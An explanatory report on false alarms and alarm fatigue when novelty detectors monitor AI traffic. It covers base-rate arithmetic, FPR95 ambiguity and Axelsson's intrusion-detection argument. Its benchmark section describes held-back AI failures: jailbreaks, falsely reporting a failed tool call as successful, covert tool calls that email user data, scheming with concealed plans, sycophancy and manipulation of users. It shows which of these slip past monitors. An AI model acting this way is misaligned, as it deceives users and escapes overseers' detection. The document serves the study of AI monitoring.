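# False alarms and alarm fatigue when novelty detectors monitor AI systems at scale

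## What does a novelty detector do, and what counts as a false alarm?

A novelty detector is a program that scores how much each new input to an AI system differs from a reference set of earlier data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Technical papers usually call it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, where "distribution" means the statistical pattern of the data that developers trained the system on. Operators want these alarms because they know least about how the system will behave on unusual inputs. But most unusual inputs are harmless, so a detector that monitors heavy traffic may raise many alarms and catch few real problems. Reviewers may then stop paying attention, and the operator has a reason to make the detector less sensitive.

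Novelty detectors are useful because developers can train and test a system on only a finite range of situations, and their evidence about its behaviour mostly stops where that range stops. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) study reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to control something (in their experiment, a simulated lunar lander). They write that a trained agent gives no assurance of appropriate behaviour outside its training distribution, so a noisy sensor or a stuck engine can lead to unsafe behaviour with no outward sign that anything has changed. Language models have a similar problem. According to Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, many of the cases in which chatbots deceive users or help with something dangerous arise in situations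 quite unlike the training data. Developers can keep adding such cases to the training data, but they cannot anticipate all of them.

### From reference data to alarm

The builder of a novelty detector must first choose what counts as normal. Feng and colleagues used conversations that a judge model had rated safe. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used about 40,000 ordinary, helpful prompts from three public collections and excluded anything harmful. Technical papers call inputs that resemble the reference data "in-distribution," which roughly means familiar.

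Next comes the score. The simplest kind measures distance from the average of past inputs. With a single measurement, say the length of a message, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the new message and the average one. With several measurements a detector has to allow for the way they move together. A height of 190 cm is unremarkable and so is a weight of 50 kg, but an adult with both is rare, and a score that treats height and weight separately will miss it. The Mahalanobis distance, a classic statistical measure, makes this correction. In its squared form the score is

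s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of measurements for the new input, μ is the average over the reference data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how far the measurements vary together. When Feng and colleagues apply this to conversations, their measurements are activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes the text.

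Another kind of score uses perplexity, which summarises how improbable a text is under a language model. The model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict only safe conversations, then scored each new conversation by the model's average perplexity on it. Text of a kind that was rare in the model's training data should score higher.

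The detector raises an alarm when an input's score exceeds a threshold. Feng and colleagues scored familiar, safe conversations held back from training and set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceeded it. This procedure needs no examples of the dangerous inputs the detector is supposed to catch, which is useful because nobody has a representative collection of unforeseen inputs.

An unusual score does not always mean the input is unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that many detectors score inputs using a classifier trained for some other task. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane happens to share the features that separate the two animals. It may also be unsure about a blurry but familiar cat. A detector built on it will then pass the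 airplane and flag the cat. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own detector, since a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that did not matter in training.

Feng and colleagues distinguish novelty detectors, which check whether anything like a conversation has come up before, from guard models, which are classifiers that developers train on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. In their example, a chatbot can operate other software through function calls. These calls always succeed in the training data, and the conversations are labelled "safe". Then a call fails in use, and the chatbot still tells the user that it has added the task to the to-do list. The guard model has learned that function calls are safe, so it does not flag the false claim. A novelty detector should flag the conversation because the error message is new,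 but how often current detectors do so has to be measured.

Like guard models, most detectors now running on live AI traffic look for specified harms, so their error rates apply to novelty detection only by analogy. A guard model's false alarms come mostly from harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones, but a novelty detector can also flag harmless conversations because they are unlike those it has seen before.

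### Harmless novelty

Inputs fall into three groups: familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs on which the AI system behaves acceptably (harmless novelty), and unfamiliar inputs on which it does not (dangerous novelty). An operator installs the detector to catch dangerous novelty, but the score only measures unfamiliarity.

Feng and colleagues built a clear example of harmless novelty by machine-translating ordinary, well-behaved conversations into Swahili. The translations look very different from the reference data, so a detector that flags them is right about novelty, but the alarm is useless because nothing is wrong. Safety engineers call this a nuisance alarm, meaning that the device correctly reports something unusual but nobody needs to act. If a false alarm is any alarm with no danger behind it, nuisance alarms are one kind, and alarms on familiar inputs are the other.

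Under this definition, whether an alarm is false depends on danger, not novelty, and some research supports that choice. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch the errors of the system it watches, and that novelty is only a proxy for error. When they brightened test photographs to a moderate level, the image classifier still labelled most of them correctly, so a detector that flagged every brightened photograph as novel would have rejected mostly correct answers. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, independently conclude that a detector should reject what the model gets wrong and keep what it gets right, however much the input has shifted. This standard can be applied to labelled test images, but live traffic has no labels, so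 operators fall back on novelty.

Guérin and colleagues add two complications. First, the boundary of the familiar is a matter of convention. They note that only the training data are familiar beyond dispute, and there is no fixed brightness at which a photograph becomes a new kind of photograph. Second, whether an input is dangerous depends on the system as well as the input. An unfamiliar input, such as a question in Swahili, may be harmless for one model and dangerous for a weaker one. It seems to follow that as AI systems get better at handling unfamiliar inputs, a detector with unchanged reference data will raise a larger share of its alarms on harmless inputs.

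### Counting the errors

Suppose a small service handles 1,000 conversations and somebody later checks every one of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, harmless | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Harmless novelty | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Dangerous novelty | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous inputs that the detector flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 39 of 990, or about 4%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are dangerous, here 6 of 45, or about 13%. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are dangerous, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. The base rate in a real service is probably far lower, and precision falls as the base rate shrinks.

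The false alarm ratio is one minus precision, about 87% in this case. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both are calculated from the same 39 false alarms. The false positive rate divides them by the number of harmless conversations, which gives 4%, while the false alarm ratio divides them by the total number of alarms. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 4% figure to an operator whose reviewers find nothing in almost nine out of ten alarms.

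The table also shows that the false positive rate depends on which harmless inputs are counted. The rate is 9 in 900, or 1%, among familiar conversations alone, but one in three among the harmless novelties. The method of Feng and colleagues sets the threshold to fix the rate on familiar inputs in advance. A "1% false positive rate" reported on that basis is therefore a setting, and it does not show how often the detector flags harmless novelties.

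This hypothetical detector identifies novelty fairly well, since 36 of its 45 alarms (80%) were for conversations that really were unfamiliar. But only 6 of the 45 alarms were worth a reviewer's time.

The table leaves out mistakes on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues stress that systems make these too, and a novelty detector isn't designed to flag them. If 5 of the 891 familiar conversations that raised no alarm had gone badly, recall over all dangers would drop from 6 in 10 to 6 in 15, or 40%, with no change in the detector's output.

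### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

In everyday use, a false positive is a harmless thing that sets off an alarm, and the false positive rate above follows that use. Much of the research literature does the reverse. "Positive" only means "belonging to the class we are looking for", and researchers who think of the detector as recognising familiar inputs call those inputs positive. A false positive is then an unfamiliar input that the detector wrongly accepts as familiar, which most people would call a miss.

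The discrepancy most affects a common statistic, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95 or FPR@95). Suppose two papers each report an FPR95 of 30%.

| | If unfamiliar inputs are "positive" | If familiar inputs are "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| What the 95% fixes | The detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs | The detector passes 95% of familiar inputs |
| What the 30% measures | Familiar inputs wrongly flagged | Unfamiliar inputs wrongly passed |
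| Unfamiliar inputs caught | 95% | 70% |
| Familiar inputs flagged | 30% | 5% |

On the 900 familiar conversations of the imaginary service, the detector in the left-hand column would raise 270 alarms and the one on the right 45. Under the right-hand reading, the share of familiar inputs flagged is 5% in every paper because the definition of the statistic fixes it there, so the reported number gives no information about false alarms.

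Papers differ on whether novel or familiar inputs count as positives. Ganguly and colleagues treat harmful prompts as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. Familiar inputs are the positives in *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025), and in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund found that some papers never state their choice, and warned that FPR95 figures from different papers can be different metrics. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes researchers for citing one another while switching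 between the two versions without saying so.

Even careful readers can misread a false positive rate (FPR), because a "false positive" can mean a missed novelty rather than a false alarm. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar inputs mistaken for familiar, but then describes it as a guide to a model's propensity for false alarms. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) promise "strict FPR control", with a limit of, say, 5%. This limits the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses. An operator worried about overloaded reviewers would need to look at the true positive rate, which is the share of familiar inputs the detector correctly accepts. The quickest way to interpret any such figure is to check whether it is a percentage of familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

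Some papers also report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gets 50%, and perfect separation gets 100%. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, but it averages over all thresholds, so it can't be used to work out how many alarms a detector would raise at a particular threshold.

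Neither version of FPR95 clearly accounts for nuisance alarms. In a standard image benchmark, the unfamiliar pictures often show things for which the classifier has no label, such as a frog shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. As Guérin and colleagues observe, the classifier cannot be right about these pictures, so harmless novelty of this kind does not exist and every alarm on an unfamiliar picture counts as a success. A chatbot has no fixed list of labels and may handle an unfamiliar request perfectly well. Counting every alarm on an unfamiliar input as a success therefore made sense for those classifiers, but it overstates how well a detector performs on a chatbot. Ganguly and colleagues explicitly carry this scoring over by including "off-topic queries" among the prompts to catch, alongside toxic content and deliberate attacks.

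### What an alarm sets off

How much trouble a false alarm causes depends on how the operator has set the system to respond. The least disruptive option is for the system to log the alarm and carry on. False alarms then cause almost no trouble, but a true alarm prevents nothing unless somebody reads the log in time.

A fallback has a less capable model, which can presumably do less damage, answer the flagged request rather than refusing it. If the alarm was false, the user gets a worse answer than the main model would have given. Mittag and colleagues mention the equivalent for machines, an agent that reverts to a safe controller.

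A block is harsher because the system withholds its answer or stops partway. Ganguly and colleagues built their detector to run while a model is still writing, so it can cut off a response. Guérin and colleagues count the harm from wrongful blocks as lost availability, the engineering term for a system's readiness to deliver correct service.

The remaining option is to send the case to a person. Yamada and colleagues give the example of a system trained on brain scans of healthy people and people with tumours. If it receives a scan from a patient with Alzheimer's disease, it should withhold its prediction and pass the scan to an expert. For chatbots, Feng and colleagues suggest that the developer's staff review the flagged conversation. Human review is the only one of these responses that can tell harmless novelty from dangerous novelty case by case, but it is also the only one that takes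 up someone's attention. Reviewers who see many alarms that needed no action may develop alarm fatigue, responding to alarms more slowly, less often or less carefully.

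## How many false alarms does the arithmetic predict?

Before sending alarms to people, an operator needs to know how many there will be and how many will be real. A table of counts gave both numbers for the imaginary service of 1,000 conversations. For a service of any size, a formula gives them from the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate. The formula applies to both guard models and novelty detectors.

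### From error rates to precision

Let D mean "this input is dangerous" and A mean "the detector raises an alarm". With the upright bar standing for "given", the base rate is P(D), recall is P(A | D), the false positive rate is P(A | not D) and precision is P(D | A). There are two ways to write the probability that an input is both dangerous and flagged:

P(D and A) = P(D) × P(A | D) = P(A) × P(D | A)

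Dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' theorem, P(D | A) = P(D) × P(A | D) / P(A). Every alarm comes from either a dangerous input or a harmless one, so P(A) is the sum of those two possibilities. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the result is

precision = b r / (b r + (1 − b) f)

In the imaginary service, b was 0.01, r was 0.6 and f was 39/990. The formula gives 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.039), or about 13%, which matches the count of 6 real alarms in 45.

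When the share of dangerous inputs, b, is small, 1 − b is almost 1, and there are roughly f / (br) false alarms for each real one, where f is the false positive rate and r is the share of dangerous inputs the detector catches. For half of the alarms to be real, f must be about br. If one input in a million is dangerous, even a detector that catches every dangerous input needs a false positive rate of about one in a million for half of its alarms to be real.

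### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

Axelsson (1999) applied this formula to detecting break-ins from computer activity logs in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He published a longer version in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

Both versions start with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the 99% of sick people who do. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging the test result without considering how rare the disease is.

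Axelsson's example is a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The installation produces about a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are suspicious, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is about 66%. If recall drops to a more realistic 70%, precision only falls to about 58%. But if recall stays perfect and the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, so at that rate the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

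Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate is the limiting factor in intrusion detection and that it must be about 1 in 100,000 per event, a level he thought might be unattainable. That figure depends on his assumed base rate, so a service with rarer dangers would need a lower false positive rate, and one under constant attack could tolerate a higher one. It also depends on his guess about how people respond to alarms. One officer could easily check the two or three alarms a day in the favourable case, but Axelsson believed that frequent false alarms would still lead the officer to ignore them all. He based this on research in plant control and had no experiments on intrusion detection to support it.

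Axelsson distinguished anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual, from signature detectors, which look for known kinds of attack. Novelty detectors correspond to the first kind, and guard models are closer to the second. When he compared published test results with his requirement, every anomaly detector had a false positive rate at least ten times too high, while the best signature detectors came close to meeting it.

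Even those good results may overstate the detectors' accuracy. In the largest evaluation, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, the signature detectors' recall fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks but their false positive rates did not rise. Axelsson conjectured that the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic, so the detectors never encountered new but harmless activity, which is the main source of false alarms in the next example. He couldn't check because US export restrictions kept him from getting the data.

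### A hundred million inputs a day

This illustrative example uses assumed numbers. An AI service receives 100 million inputs a day, of which 1 million (1%) are novel but harmless and 10 are novel and dangerous. The detector flags 90% of novel inputs, whether harmless or dangerous, and 0.1% of familiar ones. The 0.1% rate is a tenth of the 1% that Feng and colleagues allowed on familiar conversations.

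| | Inputs a day | Share flagged | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, harmless | 98,999,990 | 0.1% | about 99,000 |
| Harmless novelty | 1,000,000 | 90% | 900,000 |
| Dangerous novelty | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | | about 999,000 |

Nine of the 999,000 alarms are real, or about one in 111,000. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing the day's alarms would take about 33,300 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 4,160 people. Each reviewer would check 240 alarms a day and find a real one about once every 460 working days.

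A hundred million inputs is modest for a large service. In August 2025 OpenAI said users were sending ChatGPT more than 3 billion messages a day, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news item that relayed CNBC. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Extrapolating from the same number of messages per user gives about 5 billion a day now. Digital Trends reports a more recent OpenAI figure for image generation alone, about 4 billion images a week, or more than half a billion a day.

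Precision depends on proportions, so it would be the same at 3 billion messages a day if the mix of inputs stayed the same. The workload would be 30 times larger and would require about 125,000 reviewers.

Eliminating every false alarm on familiar inputs would improve precision only from one in 111,000 to one in 100,000. These errors are plain mistakes and a reasonable place to start, but the detector would still raise 900,009 alarms a day. Nine would be real, and the other 900,000 would be nuisance alarms on harmless novelty.

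Algebra shows why this is a ceiling. Let h be the share of inputs that are harmless novelties. If the detector never flags a familiar input and flags both kinds of novelty at the same rate r, then

precision = b r / (b r + h r) = b / (b + h)

The rate r cancels out, so a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar input and nothing else, would have the same precision as one that misses half of them. Moving the threshold doesn't change precision if it changes both flag rates in the same proportion. Precision can improve only if the detector flags dangerous novelty at a higher rate than harmless novelty, and a score that measures only unfamiliarity doesn't guarantee that.

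Suppose the operator wants one alarm in ten to be real. With nine real alarms a day, the detector can raise only 81 false ones. Over nearly 100 million harmless inputs, that is a false positive rate of about 8 in 10 million. Reviewers would have 90 alarms a day, or three hours' work for one person. But even if the detector raised no false alarms on familiar inputs, it could flag at most 0.008% of harmless novel inputs while still having to flag 90% of dangerous ones.

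An operator worried about a catastrophe might accept far fewer than one real alarm in ten. If one alarm in a hundred were real, the detector could raise 891 false alarms a day, and four reviewers could check them all. This would require a false positive rate of about 9 in a million, close to Axelsson's 1 in 100,000, though he needed that rate to make more than half of the alarms real.

### Verifying a rate of 8 in 10 million

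A developer who claims such a low rate has to show it on test data. Suppose the detector has a true false positive rate of p and the developer runs it on n harmless inputs, each independent of the others. The probability that it raises no false alarm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

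After n harmless inputs without a false alarm, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 81 in 100 million, the developer would need about 3.7 million harmless inputs without a false alarm.

Typical research collections are far smaller. If a detector flagged none of 40,000 harmless prompts, about as many as Ganguly and colleagues used to build theirs, the rule of three would only put its false alarm rate below 7.5 in 100,000. On 100 million inputs a day, the detector could still raise up to 7,500 false alarms.

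The test is also easy to fail. A detector whose true false alarm rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of processing 3.7 million inputs without a false alarm. The chance is about 22% at half that rate and about 74% at a tenth of it. One false alarm raises the number of inputs needed to about 5.9 million. Developers should therefore plan for a test much larger than the minimum, or build a detector with a false alarm rate well below the limit.

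A large operator that receives 100 million inputs a day would get 3.7 million in about 53 minutes, so it could collect enough by running the detector silently on live traffic. People would need to check only the alarms, because dangerous inputs are so rare that the sample would contain fewer than one on average. But the rule of three assumes that the test inputs are like future ones, and an hour of traffic on a Tuesday morning comes from particular time zones and includes nothing from next month's product launch.

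Testing the detector only on harmless novelties takes far fewer inputs. If all false alarms come from that group, the detector may flag at most 81 in a million of them, and about 37,000 examples without an alarm would be enough to show that it meets this limit. But those examples would have to represent the harmless novelties still to come, and nobody has such a collection. Translations into Swahili, like those of Feng and colleagues, cover only one kind.

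None of the tests in this section so far measures recall, so a detector that never raises an alarm would pass them all. Developers have to estimate recall from examples they construct themselves, because the expected number of dangerous inputs in 53 minutes of traffic is 0.37.

### Repeated checks

The calculation so far assumes one check per input. Many systems will make more, because the operator runs several detectors or checks a conversation again after every message. If each check has a false positive rate of f and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is

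1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f at 0.1%, a conversation of 50 messages has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Twenty different detectors, each at 0.1%, would together flag about 2% of familiar inputs. In the 100-million example, they would flag nearly 2 million familiar inputs a day instead of 99,000.

AI agents make the problem worse because they carry out long tasks in many steps. If each step is checked at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 0.1% for the whole task would require a rate of about one in a million per step. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that Mediasat describes as always on, have no natural end to their sessions, so any fixed rate above zero will eventually produce a false alarm. If the alarm triggers a block, the agent stops in the middle of its user's work.

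Checks within a conversation are not independent, because the messages share a topic and a language. A detector that flags one message will probably flag the next one too, so false alarms will bunch in fewer conversations than the formula predicts. In the extreme case where every check in a conversation gives the same result, the chance of a false alarm is f however long the conversation runs. Bunching spares some users, but the average number of false alarms is still k × f per conversation. Grouping the alarms from each conversation into one case would give reviewers fewer cases.

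Repetition also gives a detector more chances to catch real danger. Axelsson noted that an intruder who poses as a legitimate user may leave traces in many more than ten records. An operator can therefore wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best time to wait after an alarm, because acting on every alarm is costly when few users are hackers. Waiting is less attractive when a single response from an AI system could do the damage.

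The main experiment on false alarms under repeated monitoring tested drift detectors rather than novelty detectors. A drift detector compares a batch of recent inputs with reference data and raises one alarm if the whole batch has shifted, whereas a novelty detector judges each input separately. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors over 30 simulated days on about 30,000 census records with 14 features, such as age. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference data itself, so nothing had changed and every alarm was false.

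The population stability index (PSI) did very badly on small batches. It sorts each feature into ten bins and compares the share of records in each bin with the reference. With 50 records a day, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days, and with 100 records on 29. This fell to about 12 days with 150 records, 1.6 with 200 and none with 300 or more. Fifty records leave about five per bin, so the shares vary widely by chance, and Singh kept the usual industry threshold of 0.2 at every batch size.

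The other detectors raised far fewer false alarms than Singh's abstract suggests. Singh describes "persistent fluctuations" in three statistical tests there, but in the detailed results none of them averages more than 0.6 false-alarm days out of 30. Even a single test a day at the 5% level that Singh used should give about 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, and fourteen independent tests a day, one per feature, should give about 15.

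Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms, but the corrected and uncorrected figures in the detailed results are identical. Perhaps the software had already applied a correction. Singh gives the corrected level as about 0.7%, but 5% divided by 14 is about 0.36%. The study is good evidence that a fixed threshold can fail badly on small samples, but the formula is a better basis for estimating how fast false alarms accumulate over repeated tests.

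A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss real shifts. Maximum mean discrepancy, one of the three tests, raised almost no false alarms but missed every shift that Singh introduced, including a 20-year change in people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised about as few false alarms and detected the age shift on 90% of the days.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time in the 100-million example shows which ones affect the result most. The reviewer numbers are again based on an assumed two minutes per alarm and an eight-hour day.

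| Change to the example | Real alarms | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 111,000 | 4,160 |
| Detector catches all ten dangerous inputs | 1 in 99,900 | 4,160 |
| No false alarms on familiar inputs | 1 in 100,000 | 3,750 |
| Harmless novelty is 0.1% of traffic, not 1% | 1 in 21,000 | 790 |
| Detector flags 9% of harmless novelty, not 90% | 1 in 21,000 | 790 |
| 10,000 dangerous inputs a day, not 10 | 1 in 112 | 4,200 |

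Recall has little effect, as Axelsson found. The base rate has by far the largest effect on precision, but it barely changes the workload, because nearly all the alarms are still false. It is also the number that operators know least about. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and asked for measurements. An operator of an AI system is in a worse position, since its records of past failures cover only those that somebody noticed. Axelsson also expected base rates to fall, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. The same could happen to an AI service if its ordinary traffic grows faster than its dangerous traffic.

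The choice of unit also changes the base rate. Axelsson counted ten log records as one event and acknowledged that this was somewhat arbitrary. For an AI service, the unit could be a message, a conversation or an agent's whole task. If each dangerous conversation contains one bad message among 50, the base rate per message is one fiftieth of the rate per conversation, so a detector that judges messages needs a much lower false positive rate to reach the same precision.

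The number of reviewers depends most on two assumptions, the share of traffic that is harmless novelty and the rate at which the detector flags it. Cutting either to a tenth reduces the number of reviewers by about four fifths. False alarms on familiar inputs then make up more than half of the total, so further progress requires reducing both kinds of false alarm. If the detector flagged 1% of harmless novelties and 0.01% of familiar inputs, it would raise about 20,000 alarms a day, which would take 83 reviewers, and about one alarm in 2,200 would be real.

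The share of harmless novelty also changes over time, sometimes because of the operator's own decisions. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image model in April 2026. Many of those requests presumably resembled earlier ones. But if a launch like that moved another 1% of traffic outside the reference data, the detector in the example would raise about 900,000 extra alarms a day, and the operator would need about 3,750 more reviewers until it updated the reference data.

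## How well do present detectors tell dangerous novelty from harmless novelty?

A novelty detector is better than picking unfamiliar inputs at random only if it flags a larger share of the dangerous ones than of the harmless ones. Feng and colleagues measured both rates for the same detectors in their MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark.

### A benchmark of unforeseen failures

It is hard to test whether a monitor catches unforeseen failures, because a commercial guard model has probably trained on most of the failures that researchers can think of, and developers would train its successor on any new ones. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset, then tested them on known failures that they had left out. The training set holds 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, with prompts from a public collection of chatbot requests.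 A language model wrote the answers, under instructions to show a given level of harmful intent, and a judge model scored the results. The monitors could also learn from about 534,000 ordinary examples of instruction-following.

The seven failures they held back were:

- Jailbreaks, in which the assistant obeys a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example by encoding it.
- Missing tools, in which the assistant claims that a failed function call succeeded or invents a function it does not have.
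- Hidden tool use, in which the assistant makes calls it never mentions. In one example it emails a user's data to somebody while checking whether 17 is prime.
- Insecure code, in which the assistant writes programs with security holes.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning shows it planning harm and concealing the plan.
- Extreme sycophancy, in which the assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
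- Controlling behaviour, in which the assistant steers users into acting against their own interests.

In the scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets, the prompts are familiar and only the answers are strange. To check that the training data lacked these failures, the researchers had a judge model search a sample of it. The judge reported matches in at most 4% of conversations for each of six failures and in 7.8% for controlling behaviour. The researchers attributed most of these matches to the judge's mistakes.

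The familiar, safe conversations that set the 1% threshold numbered 2,160, so about 22 of them fix it for everything that follows.

### How the two detectors compute their scores

The perplexity detector uses a language model trained on both sides of safe conversations. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives token i, based on the tokens before it, and there are n tokens, the usual formula is

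perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a few very surprising tokens barely change it. A conversation of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a perplexity of 2. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of one in a thousand, perplexity rises only to about 2.3. If 100 of them have a probability of one in ten, it rises to about 4.5. A lie about a function call resembles the case with five unusual tokens, while sycophancy resembles the case with 100 because flattery runs through the whole answer.

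The Mahalanobis detector represents each conversation as a list of numbers, which are the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token. The last token is the only position that can draw on the whole text. The researchers recorded these activations for every safe training conversation, then computed their average and covariance matrix for the distance formula.

Using activations from the guard model's last token raised recall six points above the guard model's own, while averaging over all the tokens, or using a model without guard training, left recall within two points of it. The comparison that favoured the last-token version used recall on the held-back failures themselves, so the published gain may be somewhat too high.

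Neither detector worked alone. The researchers added its score to the guard model's:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, without using any held-back failures. Because the scores are added together, a low score from a guard model that is confident a conversation is safe can cancel a high novelty score.

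### What the detectors caught

These are the shares of conversations that each monitor flagged, for versions built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters.

| | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
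| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without familiar harm | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the row for familiar harm, which can be caught without a novelty detector. With that row excluded, the two detectors together raise average recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. More than half of that gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming.

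The detectors barely work on deceptive function calls and insecure code. With both detectors running, the monitor flagged 0.7% of the missing-tools conversations and 0.6% of the insecure code, less than the 1% of ordinary safe conversations it flags by design. The missing-tools set includes the chatbot that claims to have added a task to the to-do list after an error. The detectors nearly always miss the error message, though a novelty detector ought to detect it.

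Mittag and colleagues found similarly uneven results in their simulated lunar lander. Several detectors reliably recognised corrupted sensor readings, but delayed readings and faults in the craft's response to its controls were difficult to detect.

Larger models help somewhat. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both detectors caught slightly more (a published average of 36.7%) than a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone (36.0%). Feng and colleagues conclude from this comparison that novelty detection should be a standard part of monitoring. Adding both detectors to the largest Gemma model raised the average by only 0.4 points, though the researchers suspect that they had trained that model poorly.

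The gain also shrinks as the threshold tightens. When the monitors were allowed to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, the two detectors added about six points to the guard model's average recall. At 0.5%, they added less than two. An operator who handles 100 million inputs a day and wants one alarm in ten to be real needs a false positive rate thousands of times lower than 0.5%. The 2,160 test conversations are too few to measure how much of the gain would remain at that rate.

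The obvious alternative to novelty detectors is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. The researchers retrained the Gemma guard model on all but one of the failure sets and tested it on the one left out. Recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, far higher than the novelty detectors achieved. Recall on hidden tool use rose from 2.8% to 40.7%, though that model had trained on the closely related missing-tools set. Recall on insecure code rose only from 0.0% to 1.9%. Elsewhere, a single model with varied training did no better than several models that had each seen one extra failure, so variety alone does not reliably prepare a guard model for new kinds of failure.

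### Ordinary conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues used 500 of their Swahili translations to measure false alarms on harmless novelty. The guard model flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

We can apply those rates to the invented service, which receives 100 million inputs a day, including a million harmless novelties and ten dangerous ones. We assume that harmless novelties set off alarms as often as the Swahili conversations did, that dangerous ones do so as often as the average held-back failure, and that 1% of familiar inputs set off an alarm.

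| | Unforeseen failures flagged | Swahili flagged | Alarms a day | Alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 31.3% | 0.0% | 990,000 | 316,000 |
| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% | 1,099,000 | 303,000 |
| With Mahalanobis | 38.1% | 98.4% | 1,974,000 | 518,000 |
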